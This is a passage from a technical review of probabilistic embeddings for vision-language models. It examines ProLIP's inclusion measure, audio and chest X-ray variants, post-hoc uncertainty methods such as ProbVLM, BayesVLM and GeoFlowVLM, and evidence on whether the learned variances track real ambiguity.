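| Mean 0, variance 4 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Mean 0, variance 100 | 1.96 | 1.81 | 47.2 |
| Mean 10, variance 1 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Mean 10, variance 4 | 6.05 | 12.8 | 50.8 |

Widening the second Gaussian from 4 to 100 raises H, as it should, but it also raises both KL divergences. When the two Gaussians have equal width, moving them apart raises KL to 50 and leaves H at zero.

The last row exposes a weakness in H. Two Gaussians ten units apart, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, hardly overlap, yet H is far higher than when they share a centre. Both integrals are nearly zero in this case, but the second is much smaller than the first, and H depends only on their ratio. In one dimension, with variances v₁ and v₂ and a distance D between the means,

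H = ½ log[v₂(v₂ + 2v₁) / (v₁(v₁ + 2v₂))] + D²[1/(v₂ + 2v₁) − 1/(v₁ + 2v₂)]

Both terms are positive whenever v₂ is larger than v₁. The sign of H therefore shows which distribution is wider, wherever the two are.

Chun and colleagues considered using the difference between the two KL divergences but rejected it because it is always positive in one of the two orders, even if neither distribution contains the other. They write that H is negative in both orders for such a pair, but this is impossible because, by definition, swapping the distributions flips the sign of H.

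In training, the position of the means matters even less. To keep the loss stable, Chun and colleagues multiply 1/σ² by a small constant in part of the formula. In H this constant cancels everywhere except in the D² term, which it shrinks. "Inclusion" in ProLIP thus means little more than "has a larger variance", and the matching loss has to keep an image and its caption close together. (A developer should also check the logarithms in the printed formula, which give the log-variances twice the weight they have in the appendix's derivation.)

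ProLIP imposes two orderings:

- The distribution of a caption should contain that of its image, because a caption mentions only some of what the image shows.
- The distribution of a masked input should contain that of the full input. For one pair in eight, the software hides 75% of the image patches and text tokens.

The first ordering has a weight of only 10⁻⁷ in the total loss, but it reverses whether images or captions are more uncertain. In the smaller experiment, the model without inclusion losses gave images an average total variance of 0.33 and captions 0.07. With the first ordering imposed, images averaged 0.008 and captions 0.23. Such a small weight can have this effect because moving the same amount of variance from every image to every caption leaves the distance of each pair, and therefore the matching loss, unchanged. ProLIP's captions are therefore more uncertain than its images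 because the developers chose this ordering, not because the model learned it from the data.

### Zero-shot accuracy

After 1.28 billion training samples, ProLIP classified 67.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 67.2% for CLIP and 67.4% for SigLIP with the same type of image encoder. It also had a higher average than CLIP over 38 tasks (57.9 against 57.1), but scored slightly lower on retrieval (53.0 against 53.4). After 12.8 billion samples, ProLIP reached 74.6% on ImageNet, while Chun and colleagues cite 73.5% for a CLIP model trained on the same number of samples.

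These leads are small compared with the effect of changing minor settings. Seven combinations of the two constants in the inclusion loss gave accuracies between 67.4% and 68.0%, and the headline result of 67.8% matches one of these runs. Without either inclusion loss, accuracy was 67.0%, slightly below CLIP.

Zero-shot accuracy is also a poor test of the variances. As in retrieval with PCME++, only the candidates' variances can change the ranking, and here the candidates are the class descriptions. ProLIP describes each class with 80 prompts, such as "a photo of a ferret", and averages their means and their variances. When Chun and colleagues instead divided the averaged variance by 80, which gives the correct variance for an average of 80 independent draws, accuracy changed from 74.58% to 74.51%. The variances thus hardly affect the classifier's accuracy, which mainly shows that training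 with distributions at this scale does not make the means worse.

Converting an already trained point model was less successful. When Chun and colleagues fine-tuned four existing models with ProLIP's losses, the models' ImageNet accuracy fell by 1.1 to 4.0 percentage points. The conversion also changed how the SigLIP models pool image features and used a fixed image resolution, so the new losses may not have caused the whole drop. *LongProLIP* (Chun and Yun, 2025) fine-tunes ProLIP to read texts of up to 256 tokens, four times the original limit.

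### Bayesian prompt re-weighting

The 80 prompts do not suit every class equally well. For example, "an origami ferret" describes few of the ferret photographs in ImageNet. Dropping high-variance prompts raised accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, so Chun and colleagues developed Bayesian prompt re-weighting, which also uses images.

For each class, the method draws sample points from the distributions of a few images. It treats the 80 prompts as a mixture of Gaussians and estimates how likely each prompt is to have produced each point. It then raises the weight of prompts that account for many points and repeats both steps until the weights settle. For the black-footed ferret, "a photo of my black-footed ferret" received a weight of 0.51, apparently because many of the photographs show the animals as pets.

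| Images used for each class | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 74.6% |
| Nearest unlabelled images | 74.7% |
| Five labelled images | 75.6% |
| Nine labelled images | 75.8% |

The abstract advertises the last figure. It requires 9,000 labelled images across the 1,000 classes, so it is no longer a zero-shot result. (The main text attributes the same gain to five images per class, but the results table lists nine.)

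Almost all of the gain appears only once labels are available, and it is little evidence that the learned variances help. The learned variances set the initial weights, with less weight for uncertain prompts. But before fitting the mixture, the method adds 0.02 to every variance for stability. Even captions that ProLIP rates as quite uncertain have a total variance of about 0.04, or 0.00005 per dimension. The added constant is several hundred times larger than this per-dimension variance, so all prompts have almost the same variance in the fitting step. The results do not include a run with identical variances for all prompts, which would show whether the learned ones contribute anything.

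### Sounds and captions

A recording, like a photograph, can fit many captions. In *ProLAP*, Manabe, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) applied ProLIP's losses to a pre-trained CLAP model, the counterpart of CLIP for sounds and texts. They fine-tuned it on two small datasets, the larger of which, AudioCaps, has about 51,000 clips. ProLIP's losses alone failed to make the text variance change much with caption length. The researchers suspect this is because they had far less data than ProLIP, which was trained on 1.28 billion examples, and a narrower range of caption lengths.

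The recipe also gave nearly the same embedding to recordings masked in different ways. This fits the weakness of H described above, because a masked input's distribution can satisfy the inclusion loss by being wide, wherever it lies. Manabe and colleagues instead masked each input in several stages and required the distribution at each stage to contain the previous one. They also added a loss that pushes the masked versions of different inputs apart. This loss does not act on the variances, because the model could otherwise reduce it by widening every distribution.

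To test the result, they had a language model write more general versions of the AudioCaps captions. The most general version contained the original caption, as measured by H, in 63% of cases with the plain recipe and 89% with both changes. Since H mostly compares widths, random guessing would score about 50%. The changes improved the ordering of the variances but barely affected retrieval. For finding sounds from captions, mean average precision was 57.3 for CLAP, 57.7 for the plain recipe and 57.2 with both changes.

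Nakagome and colleagues object to masking sounds because it can remove a dog's bark completely but barely change a recording of steady rain. Their model, MixProLAP, overlays two recordings instead and joins their captions with a word such as "and". The inclusion loss then requires the mixture to contain each original recording and the joined caption to contain each original caption.

A wider distribution is plausible for a recording with more sounds, because a clip with a dog and rain fits captions about either. For captions, the loss reverses ProLIP's order. "A dog barks and rain falls" fits fewer recordings than "a dog barks", so its distribution should be narrower, but the loss pushes it to be wider.

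The retrieval results were mixed. Nakagome and colleagues trained on two datasets and tested each model on both. MixProLAP ranked a correct caption first more often than CLAP in all four combinations, but it ranked the correct sound first more often in only one. When they tested ProLAP's masking approach, it ranked the correct sound first for 21.7% of AudioCaps captions, compared with 26.9% for their CLAP baseline. Manabe and colleagues had found that ProLAP did slightly better than CLAP on this measure. The two groups used different training settings, and their CLAP baselines scored very differently (26.9% and 41.9%), so it is unclear which approach is better.

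### Chest X-rays and reports

Elallaf and colleagues train MedProbCLIP on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 368,948 chest X-rays with radiology reports. During training, the model receives two views of a patient's chest and two sections of the report. It compares image with image and text with text, as well as image with text. After training, it needs only one view and one section.

Their distance also differs from that of PCME++, although they describe it as the same. For each dimension it is

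½[(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²) + log(σ₁² + σ₂²)]

Up to a constant, this is the negative log-density for two independent draws to coincide. In PCME++ and ProLIP, more variance always increases the distance. Here it reduces the distance as long as the combined variance is smaller than the squared gap between the means, and increases it beyond that point. A wide distribution can therefore bring an image closer to a report that lies far away. (The printed loss would also reward small distances for unmatched pairs, which is presumably a misprint.)

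| Model | Embedding | Several views in training | Sum of eight recall rates (maximum 800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Point | No | 346.3 |
| PCME++ | Distribution | No | 327.5 |
| CXR-CLIP | Point | Yes | 406.8 |
| MedProbCLIP | Distribution | Yes | 438.6 |

Elallaf and colleagues trained all four models on the same data with the same pre-trained encoders. The single-view model with distributions did worse than the single-view point model. MedProbCLIP, which uses distributions and multiple views, did better than CXR-CLIP, the multi-view point model, but the two also differ in their losses. The gap between the single-view and multi-view point models suggests that the extra views matter more than the distributions. The comparison lacks a ProLIP baseline, which would show whether the new distance is an improvement.

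Elallaf and colleagues also let each model skip the queries it was least confident about and measured how the error rate rose as the model answered more of them. MedProbCLIP had the best or second-best result at every recall level. PCME++'s error rate rose fastest, even though it also predicts a variance for every input.

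## Adding distributions to a model that is already trained

ProLIP needed more than a billion training samples before its variances were usable, and most users already have a dual encoder they want to keep. Post-hoc methods leave the encoders unchanged and estimate uncertainty from their output vectors or, for BayesVLM, from their last layers.

A trained encoder gives the same vector each time it is run on the same photograph, so a distribution added to it has to describe something other than variation between runs. Researchers have used distributions to describe the matches around an embedding, the weights that the training data would have allowed, and the regions of the space where data lie. These choices can lead to opposite estimates of uncertainty for the same input. For example, the caption "a pet" has many matches, so a distribution over its matches should be wide. But it is also an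 ordinary phrase in a well-populated part of the space, so a method that detects unfamiliar inputs should assign it low uncertainty.

### A distribution around each embedding

Upadhyay, Karthik and colleagues (2023), in *ProbVLM*, train two small networks, called adapters, on top of a frozen model (one whose weights stay fixed). One adapter handles image embeddings and the other text embeddings. Each receives an embedding z and outputs a centre ẑ, a scale α and a shape β, which define a generalised Gaussian:

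p(z) = β / (2αΓ(1/β)) · exp(−(|z − ẑ|/α)^β)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. With β = 2 the distribution is an ordinary Gaussian, and smaller values of β make large deviations more likely. The variance is α²Γ(3/β)/Γ(1/β), although the paper's formula has σ² in place of α² by mistake.

The training loss has two parts. The reconstruction part is lower when a distribution gives a high density to the embedding it came from. The cross-modal part is lower when an image's distribution gives a high density to its caption's embedding, and when the caption's distribution does the same for the image's embedding. Upadhyay and colleagues started from the probability that draws from the image's and caption's distributions coincide, which is also the basis of MedProbCLIP's distance. For generalised Gaussians, this probability has no formula that can be computed quickly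 enough for training, so they replaced one of the two distributions with the observed embedding.

With the reconstruction part alone, the spread would mean little, because it would only measure the adapter's own reconstruction error. For β = 2 and a reconstruction error e, the loss is (e/α)² + log α plus a constant. It is lowest at α² = 2e², where the variance equals e². An adapter that copied perfectly would therefore give every input a variance of zero, however vague the input was.

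The cross-modal part connects the spread to ambiguity. If the training data pair similar captions with very different photographs, the captions' distributions have to cover all of those photographs. The spread at a point in the embedding space therefore describes how far nearby embeddings tended to be from their partners. It cannot reflect anything the encoder has discarded, so if a sharp photograph and a blurred one land on the same point, they get the same distribution.

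Distance to a partner is also a noisy sign of ambiguity, because CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of the sphere. Maggio and Carlone's average cosine of 0.243 for matched pairs corresponds to a distance of 1.23, compared with 1.35 for mismatched pairs. Even a caption that fits only one photograph lies far from that photograph, so the distribution has to span this gap before it can reflect any ambiguity.

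ProbVLM estimates epistemic uncertainty with dropout, which switches off a random 10% of the adapter's units during training. Upadhyay and colleagues leave dropout on after training, run the adapter several times and measure how much ẑ varies. They add this variance to that of the generalised Gaussian to get the total uncertainty. However, only the adapter changes between runs, so the dropout variance can be high even for a type of image that CLIP has learned well, if the adapter's much smaller training set contained few examples of it.

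*Probabilistic Embeddings for Frozen Vision-Language Models* (Venkataramanan, Bodesheim and Denzler, 2025) introduces GroVE, which uses Gaussian processes instead of neural adapters. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Given known values at some points, it predicts the value at a new point as a Gaussian, which is narrow near the known points and wide far from them.

GroVE assigns each training pair a single point in a low-dimensional latent space. One Gaussian process maps this point to the image embedding and another maps it to the text embedding. Training adjusts the points and the two processes to reproduce both embeddings, while a second loss term makes the predicted image and text distributions more similar. The computation required for an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of pairs, N. GroVE summarises the data with M inducing points,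 which reduces the computation to the order of NM². For 100,000 pairs and 500 inducing points, this is a reduction by a factor of 40,000.

A new image or text has no latent point yet, so GroVE starts from a random one and adjusts it step by step until the Gaussian process reproduces the new embedding as closely as it can. The Gaussian process's prediction at that point, a mean and a variance for each dimension, is the probabilistic embedding. GroVE therefore has to run an optimisation for each query, whereas ProbVLM needs only a pass through a small network.

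The standard formula for the variance at a latent point x is

k(x, x) − A(K − S)Aᵀ

where k measures how strongly the values at two points are related, K contains k for all pairs of inducing points, S is the remaining uncertainty about the values there, and A weights the inducing points by their relevance to x. GroVE's k equals 1 for identical points. At an inducing point with a known value, S is 0 and the variance is 1 − 1 = 0. Far from all inducing points, A is 0 and the variance is 1. (The printed formula has the opposite sign on the second term, which would give a variance of 2 exactly where the value is known.)

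### Distributions on the sphere

ProbVLM and GroVE define their distributions in ordinary Euclidean space, but normalised embeddings lie on the surface of a sphere, which a Gaussian fits badly in high dimensions. For example, a Gaussian in 1,024 dimensions might have a mean of length one and a total variance of 0.5, spread equally over the dimensions. The squared length of a draw then averages 1.5, with a standard deviation of only 0.05, because the many small deviations add up to almost the same total every time. A draw on the sphere would be ten standard deviations below that average. Almost all of the probability therefore lies in a thin shell outside the sphere, where there are no normalised embeddings.

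Nautiyal and colleagues observed this when they trained a Euclidean version of GeoFlowVLM, their own post-hoc method. All of its training embeddings lay on the sphere, but only 2% of the samples it generated did. This matters more for a method that uses the value of the density than for one that only ranks captions by their spread, because the density comes from a distribution that mostly covers points where no embedding can lie.

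AsymVLM, from Ju, Andersson and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the Asymmetric Uncertainty Structure of Pre-trained VLMs on the Unit Hypersphere*, uses distributions that exist only on the sphere. The simplest is the von Mises–Fisher distribution:

p(z) = C(κ) · exp(κ μ·z)

The vector μ is the mean direction, and κ sets how tightly the distribution concentrates around it. When κ = 0, the distribution covers the sphere evenly. The constant C(κ) makes the total probability one, but it is hard to compute in high dimensions, so AsymVLM approximates it. A second version uses the power spherical distribution, whose density is proportional to (1 + μ·z)^κ and whose constant can be computed exactly.

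AsymVLM gives distributions only to texts. A small adapter turns each text embedding into μ and κ, while image embeddings remain points. The researchers argue that a text is inherently ambiguous, since the word "dog" applies to many animals, but a photograph of a dog shows one particular animal, so uncertainty about an image mostly comes from gaps in the training data. They assume that an image identifies its object. This is not true of the partly covered digits in Oh and colleagues' experiments, and AsymVLM cannot represent that kind of ambiguity.

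For a batch of B pairs, AsymVLM computes the log-density of every image under every caption's distribution. It then applies CLIP's softmax loss to the resulting B × B table. Each entry equals κ μ·z + log C(κ), so if every caption had the same κ, the loss would be CLIP's with a different temperature.

This also shows how training determines κ. When the softmax compares one caption with all images, log C(κ) is the same in every entry and cancels, so κ acts as a separate temperature for that caption. For example, if two images have cosine similarities of 0.30 and 0.28 with a caption, and κ and the global temperature multiply to 100, the softmax gives the first image a probability of 88%. If the first image is the labelled match in only 75% of such cases, the loss is lowest when the product is 55, so training reduces κ. When the softmax compares one image with all captions, log C(κ) differs between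 captions and doesn't cancel. It lowers every score of a caption with a high κ, and only images close to μ have a high enough similarity to offset this.

### A distribution over the weights

*Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (Baumann, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces BayesVLM, which estimates how much an embedding would change if training had ended with slightly different weights. In CLIP, each encoder ends in a linear layer. For images, this layer multiplies the internal features φ by a weight matrix P to give the embedding before rescaling, g = Pφ. The layer for texts has its own matrix, Q. BayesVLM puts a distribution on P and Q and treats the rest of both encoders as fixed.

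It uses the Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. The width comes from the curvature of the loss. If the loss rises steeply when a weight changes, the data determine that weight precisely and its variance is small. In symbols, the covariance of the weights is

Σ = (H + λI)⁻¹

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss summed over the training data. The term λI comes from weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights.

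The contrastive loss makes this difficult, because Bayesian methods normally assume independent data points and the loss compares each pair with its whole batch. Baumann and colleagues estimate the distributions of the two matrices separately, holding all text embeddings fixed for P and all image embeddings fixed for Q. This ignores combined changes to both matrices. They found that the part of the curvature linking the two was moderate, so the simplification loses some information.

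The size of H is another obstacle. A matrix of 512 × 768 weights has 393,216 entries, and its covariance matrix would have about 155 billion. BayesVLM approximates H as a combination of two small matrices, a 768 × 768 matrix for the features and a 512 × 512 matrix for the outputs. Baumann and colleagues computed them once from 327,000 image-text pairs and scaled the result to represent a larger dataset. They chose the scaling factor using labelled ImageNet photographs, so the method needs some labelled data, although it needs no training.

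The covariance of an image embedding then has a simple form:

Cov(g) = (φᵀÃ⁻¹φ) · B̃⁻¹

The matrix B̃⁻¹ is the same for every image, so all image embeddings have the same shape of uncertainty and differ only in the factor in front. The matrix Ã records which feature directions are common in the 327,000 pairs. Suppose it has the value 100 for a common direction and 1 for a rare one. A feature vector of length one then gets a factor of 0.01 along the common direction and 1 along the rare one. BayesVLM thus assigns a large variance to inputs with unusual features, whether or not the inputs are ambiguous. For example, a sketch gets a small variance if the fixed part of the encoder maps it to the features of a cat photograph.

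BayesVLM carries this variance through to the cosine similarity with a formula that Baumann and colleagues call ProbCosine. The expected similarity of an image embedding g and a text embedding h is approximately

μ(g)·μ(h) / √[(‖μ(g)‖² + v(g)) (‖μ(h)‖² + v(h))]

where v is the total variance. A second formula gives the variance of the similarity. Because the Gaussians describe embeddings before they are rescaled to length one, BayesVLM avoids the mismatch between Gaussians and the sphere.

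The photograph from the first section, which scored 0.25 against "dog" and 0.22 against "cat", illustrates the effect on a classification. This example assumes 512 dimensions, an image mean of length one, a total image variance of 0.5 spread evenly, and exact text embeddings. The expected similarities drop to 0.204 and 0.180, and the softmax share of "dog" falls from 95% to 92%. BayesVLM then accounts for the variance of the similarities with the probit approximation, which in its common form divides each scaled similarity by √(1 + πs²/8), where s² is the variance of that scaled similarity. Here s² is 6.5, which lowers the share of "dog" to 79%.

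In BayesVLM, an image's variance reduces its similarity to every class by the same factor, so it works like a separate temperature for each image. The order of the classes can change only if their text embeddings have different variances. The calculation adds less than 5% to the running time of a small CLIP model and less than 1% to that of the largest.

### A distribution of the data

Another way to find unreliable predictions is to check whether an input resembles known data. In *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Haghighat and colleagues (2025) do this separately for each class. They pass labelled images through the frozen image encoder and fit one Gaussian to the embeddings of each class. Comparing images only with other images avoids the gap between image and text embeddings. The method needs no training, and Lin and colleagues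 report that ten images per class are enough.

Ten images are too few to estimate a covariance matrix for hundreds of dimensions. Their deviations from the mean span at most nine directions, and the estimated variance in every other direction is zero, so the density is undefined. Lin and colleagues therefore reduce the embeddings to the 128 directions in which the training images vary most. With few images, they also drop the correlations and keep only the variance in each direction.

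For a new image, CLIP predicts a class as usual. The method then computes the image's log-density under each class's Gaussian and converts these values into probabilities with a softmax. It averages the predicted class's probability with the probability CLIP's own softmax gives that class. The uncertainty is one minus this average.

The softmax removes information about how typical the image is overall. Suppose a familiar image has a log-density of −80 under the predicted class and −82 under its nearest competitor. The predicted class then gets a share of 88%. For a strange image with log-densities of −400 and −420, the share is almost 100%, although the image fits neither class. The score can therefore identify images that fall between classes or look more like another class, but an object outside the label list may still appear certain.

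*Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps both pieces of information. The method models the embeddings as a mixture of class Gaussians with a shared covariance matrix. It calculates the negative log-density of the mixture, which is high for the strange image, and the entropy of the class shares, which is high for an image between classes. A small network combines these two values with the embedding to predict whether CLIP is wrong. The method also updates the Gaussians with unlabelled test images. This helps it follow a change in the data, but a long run of strange images could make such images look typical.

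*Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Pre-trained VLMs via Riemannian Flow Matching* (Ju, Nautiyal and colleagues, 2026) presents REPVLM, a method that needs no classes. It learns one density for image embeddings and another for text embeddings, both over the whole sphere, and measures the uncertainty of an embedding z as −log p(z).

REPVLM learns a density using flow matching. Each training step samples a random point on the sphere, a real embedding and a time between 0 and 1. It places a marker on the shortest arc from the random point to the embedding, and the time sets how far along the arc the marker sits. A network learns to predict the marker's velocity as it moves along the arc. After training on many arcs, the network's predicted velocities form a flow that carries evenly spread points to where the embeddings are. A single network learns both densities, with the modality as an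 extra input.

To evaluate the density of an embedding, REPVLM runs the flow backwards and keeps track of how much it compresses the space along the way. If a small patch of the sphere shrinks to half its size on its way to the data, the density there doubles:

log p(z) = log p₀ − ∫ div v dt

Here p₀ is the uniform density at the start, and div v, the divergence of the velocity, is negative where the flow compresses. Computing the divergence exactly in 1,024 dimensions takes 1,024 backward passes through the network at every step. REPVLM estimates it from random directions, which takes only a few passes.

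The researchers justify treating low density as a sign of epistemic uncertainty in three steps. First, an embedding is uncertain if small changes to the encoder's weights would move it a lot, which follows from a linear approximation. Second, they expect this sensitivity to be low where the encoder had much training data, though they acknowledge that this is only a tendency. Third, they expect inputs that are common in the data to land in dense parts of the sphere, which they acknowledge is an empirical assumption.

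The second step does not hold for the last layer on its own. If g = Pφ, the sensitivity of g to P depends only on the length of φ, not on how familiar φ is. BayesVLM accounts for familiarity through the covariance of the weights, which is small in the directions that the data cover well. This supports the link between plentiful data and low uncertainty, but through the covariance rather than the sensitivity. The third step is harder to defend, because an encoder can place an unfamiliar sketch in the middle of a dense group of cat photographs.

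### A joint density of images and texts

Separate densities for images and texts do not capture which images go with which texts. GeoFlowVLM extends REPVLM's approach to image-text pairs. Nautiyal and colleagues train one model on a million pairs to provide four densities: p(image), p(text), p(image | text) and p(text | image). During training, a mask marks each embedding as generated, observed or absent. To learn p(image | text), for example, the model moves the image embedding along its arc while the text embedding stays in place.

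If the four densities are consistent, knowing the text should raise the log-density of the image, on average, by as much as knowing the image raises that of the text. This average gain is the mutual information, which cannot be negative. In a first version with a single network, the two gains were −24.1 and −487.8 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). Nautiyal and colleagues then split the network into one part for p(image) and p(text) and another that learns the correction to apply when the paired text or image is known. The gains became 34.5 and 35.6 nats.

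A smaller split network gave 60.8 and 63.0 after the same number of training steps, and the final CLIP version gave 27 and 28. Because the true mutual information is a single number, the check shows that the densities are consistent but doesn't show that they are accurate.

**The aleatoric score.** Suppose a search for a caption T has a set of candidate images. One of them is the true match, drawn from p(image | T), and the others are random images drawn from p(image). The probability of the whole set if candidate j is the match is

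p(Iⱼ | T) × ∏ p(Iₖ) over all k ≠ j = [p(Iⱼ | T) / p(Iⱼ)] × ∏ p(Iₖ) over all k

The last product is the same for every j. The best ranking therefore orders the candidates by the ratio p(Iⱼ | T)/p(Iⱼ). The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information. If it is close to zero even for images that fit the caption, nothing distinguishes the match from a random image. GeoFlowVLM averages it over images drawn from p(image | T) and changes the sign:

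u(T) = −E[log p(I | T) − log p(I)] = −KL( p(I | T) ‖ p(I) )

KL divergence is never negative, so the highest possible score is zero, for a caption that does not narrow down the images at all.

A small discrete example is a collection in which 45% of the images show dogs, 45% cats, 5% okapis and 5% tapirs. When a caption fits two of these animals, each has probability 0.5. The caption "a pet" fits dogs and cats, so its score is −log(0.5/0.45) = −0.11.

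| Caption | Entropy over the four animals | Aleatoric score | Fitting images among 100 random ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an animal" | 1.02 | 0 | 100 |
| "a pet" | 0.69 | −0.11 | 90 |
| "a dog" | 0 | −0.80 | 45 |
| "an okapi or a tapir" | 0.69 | −2.30 | 10 |
| "an okapi" | 0 | −3.00 | 5 |

"A pet" and "an okapi or a tapir" each leave two equally likely animals, so they have the same entropy. But a search for "a pet" can return nine times as many wrong images, and only the aleatoric score reflects this difference. In this example, e raised to the power of the score equals the share of images in the collection that fit the caption.

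The conditional density can also have several peaks, such as one for dogs and one for cats, whereas ProbVLM and AsymVLM have to cover both with a single peak. However, the score depends on the training pairs because it involves a comparison with p(image). In an archive of only cat photographs, the caption "a cat" would not help find a particular one, but its score would stay the same.

To estimate the score, GeoFlowVLM generates eight image embeddings for each caption and evaluates both densities for each embedding. This takes 6.6 milliseconds per query.

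**The epistemic score.** For zero-shot classification, GeoFlowVLM takes the class T₁ that the frozen model ranks first for an image I and computes

u(I) = −log p(I, T₁) = −log p(I) − log p(T₁ | I)

The first term is large for an unusual image, and the second is large if the training data rarely pair such images with the predicted class. REPVLM's score for a classification, −log p(I) − log p(T₁), treats the image and the class as independent. If the frozen model labels an ordinary photograph of a dog as "cat", REPVLM's score is low because both the photograph and the label are common. GeoFlowVLM's score is higher because photographs of dogs rarely have captions about cats. If both methods assigned the same densities to images and the same densities to texts, their scores would differ by exactly the pointwise mutual information of the image and the class.

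The second term also makes the score less purely epistemic. If a photograph could equally well show a husky or a wolf, the conditional density is split between the two labels, and halving it adds 0.69 to the score even if the training data contain plenty of both animals. The epistemic score takes 0.69 milliseconds per image to compute, about three times as long as REPVLM's.

### Aleatoric, epistemic or both

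The REPVLM and GeoFlowVLM papers both classify earlier methods by the kind of uncertainty they capture. The last column of the table gives these classifications.

| Method | Distribution over | Data needed | Work for each input | Published label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProbVLM | Matches around an embedding | Image-text pairs | One pass through an adapter, several for dropout | Both |
| GroVE | Embeddings predicted from a latent point | Image-text pairs | An optimisation | Aleatoric |
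| AsymVLM | Images that fit a text | Image-text pairs | One pass through an adapter | Aleatoric |
| BayesVLM | Last-layer weights | Image-text pairs, some labelled images | A closed formula | Aleatoric |
| Class-wise Gaussians | Images of each class | Labelled images | One density for each class | None |
| REPVLM | Images and texts separately | Image-text pairs | A density from a flow | Epistemic |
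| GeoFlowVLM | Images and texts jointly | Image-text pairs | Samples and densities from a flow | Both |

The REPVLM paper's label for BayesVLM looks wrong. Like ProLIP, BayesVLM outputs a distribution for each embedding, but its variance comes from uncertainty about the weights and shrinks as the data cover more feature directions. This variance is therefore epistemic under the definition in the first section.

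GroVE is harder to classify. The variance of a Gaussian process falls when more data lie near the latent point, which is also epistemic behaviour. But GroVE's second loss term penalises differences between the predicted image and text distributions, and wider distributions reduce that penalty when their means differ, so ambiguous pairs can also raise the variance. The formula alone does not show which effect is stronger.

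The epistemic scores also differ in which model's uncertainty they measure. GeoFlowVLM estimates its densities from a million captioned web images, not from CLIP's training data. If CLIP was trained on many sketches but the million images include few, a sketch gets a high score even though CLIP handles it well. Nautiyal and colleagues list this as a limitation. BayesVLM comes closer to measuring the encoder's own uncertainty when the encoder's training data are public, because the curvature can then be estimated from those data, as Baumann and colleagues did for their main tests.

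## What embedding uncertainty measures, and how well

A network can output a variance for every input whether or not that variance reflects real uncertainty. Kirchhof (2024), in *Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision*, recalls a visitor to his conference poster asking, "how do you know that these variances are *correct*?" One answer is a proof that the variances are correct under strict conditions. The other evidence comes from testing whether inputs with high uncertainty are the ones that people disagree about or that models get wrong.

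### A proof for idealised data

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Oh (2023) give the proof in *Probabilistic Contrastive Learning Recovers the Correct Aleatoric Uncertainty of Ambiguous Inputs*. They assume that every image comes from a hidden vector z, which lies on a sphere and describes the image's content. Blur, cropping or an awkward viewpoint can destroy some of this information, so several hidden vectors could have produced the same image. The best an encoder can do is output the distribution of z given the image x. Kirchhof and colleagues assume this is a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the kind AsymVLM uses, with mean direction μ(x) and a concentration κ(x) that is low for ambiguous images.

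The MCInfoNCE loss resembles CLIP's. It draws a vector from each input's predicted distribution and computes the softmax probability of the true partner among the candidates. It repeats this 512 times, averages the probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the average.

With unlimited mismatched candidates, this loss is lowest when the predicted distributions make every pair of inputs as likely to match as the true distributions do. The likelihood of a match depends only on the cosine between the two means and on the two concentrations, κ. Kirchhof and colleagues show that the predicted and true likelihoods can agree for all pairs only if all the cosines and concentrations agree too. The predicted means may therefore differ from the true ones by a rotation of the whole sphere, which leaves every cosine unchanged, but each predicted κ must equal the true one.

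This guarantee does not extend to PCME++ or ProLIP, because their learned offset b can absorb a change in the overall level of the variances. MCInfoNCE has no such offset. The theorem also assumes that the developer knows how close the hidden vectors of matching inputs are. Chun and colleagues cite the theorem in support of probabilistic embeddings, but it does not cover ProLIP's loss.

Image-text data from the web break most of the theorem's other assumptions.

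| Assumption | Web image-text data |
|---|---|
| Hidden vectors spread evenly over the sphere | Some subjects are far more common than others |
| Matching inputs always come from nearby hidden vectors | Some captions have little to do with their image |
| The distribution for each input has one peak | "A person is walking" fits scenes in rain and in sunshine |
| All inputs go through one encoder | Images and texts have separate encoders and occupy separate regions |

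Unlabelled matches are less of a problem. The theorem's "mismatches" are random draws, so it already allows for some of them to fit.

Kirchhof and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data with known distributions, and the method recovered the order of the uncertainties much better than their size. When the true κ lay between 16 and 32, the predicted values had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the true ones, but a root-mean-square error of 6.15. Guessing 24 every time would give an error of only 4.6 if the true values were spread evenly over that range. For clearer inputs, with κ between 64 and 128, the error was 125, although a constant guess of 96 could never be wrong by more than 32. The predictions were overconfident, which the researchers attribute to the limited number of samples in the loss.

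The order also held when the true distributions had a different shape from the predicted ones. The rank correlation for spread was 0.70 for Gaussians and 0.66 for Laplace distributions, compared with 0.75 for the correct shape. None of the experiments enforced an even spread over the sphere, so that assumption seems to matter little. But all the distributions had a single peak, and all the inputs were of one type.

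### Human disagreement

The same researchers then used CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs in ten classes with about fifty human labels per image. If annotators disagree about an image, it is probably ambiguous. In a second test, they cropped the images by varying amounts, because a smaller crop contains less information. The table compares MCInfoNCE with two older losses: Hedged Instance Embedding, which PCME, PCME++ and ProLIP are derived from, and the expected likelihood kernel, the basis of MedProbCLIP's distance.

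| Loss | True certainty, artificial data | Annotator disagreement | Cropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged Instance Embedding | −0.02 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Expected likelihood kernel | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| MCInfoNCE | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.68 |

All values are rank correlations with the model's estimates. The kernel did best on artificial data and worst on photographs. Hedged Instance Embedding failed completely on artificial data but matched MCInfoNCE on photographs. Success on artificial data is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on photographs.

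A correlation of 0.29 with human disagreement is weak, though it may understate what the embeddings capture, because annotators could only disagree about which of ten classes an image belonged to. The correlations with cropping are stronger, but Kirchhof and colleagues chose which training epoch to keep by measuring this correlation on validation data, which biases it upward.

### What ProLIP's variances track

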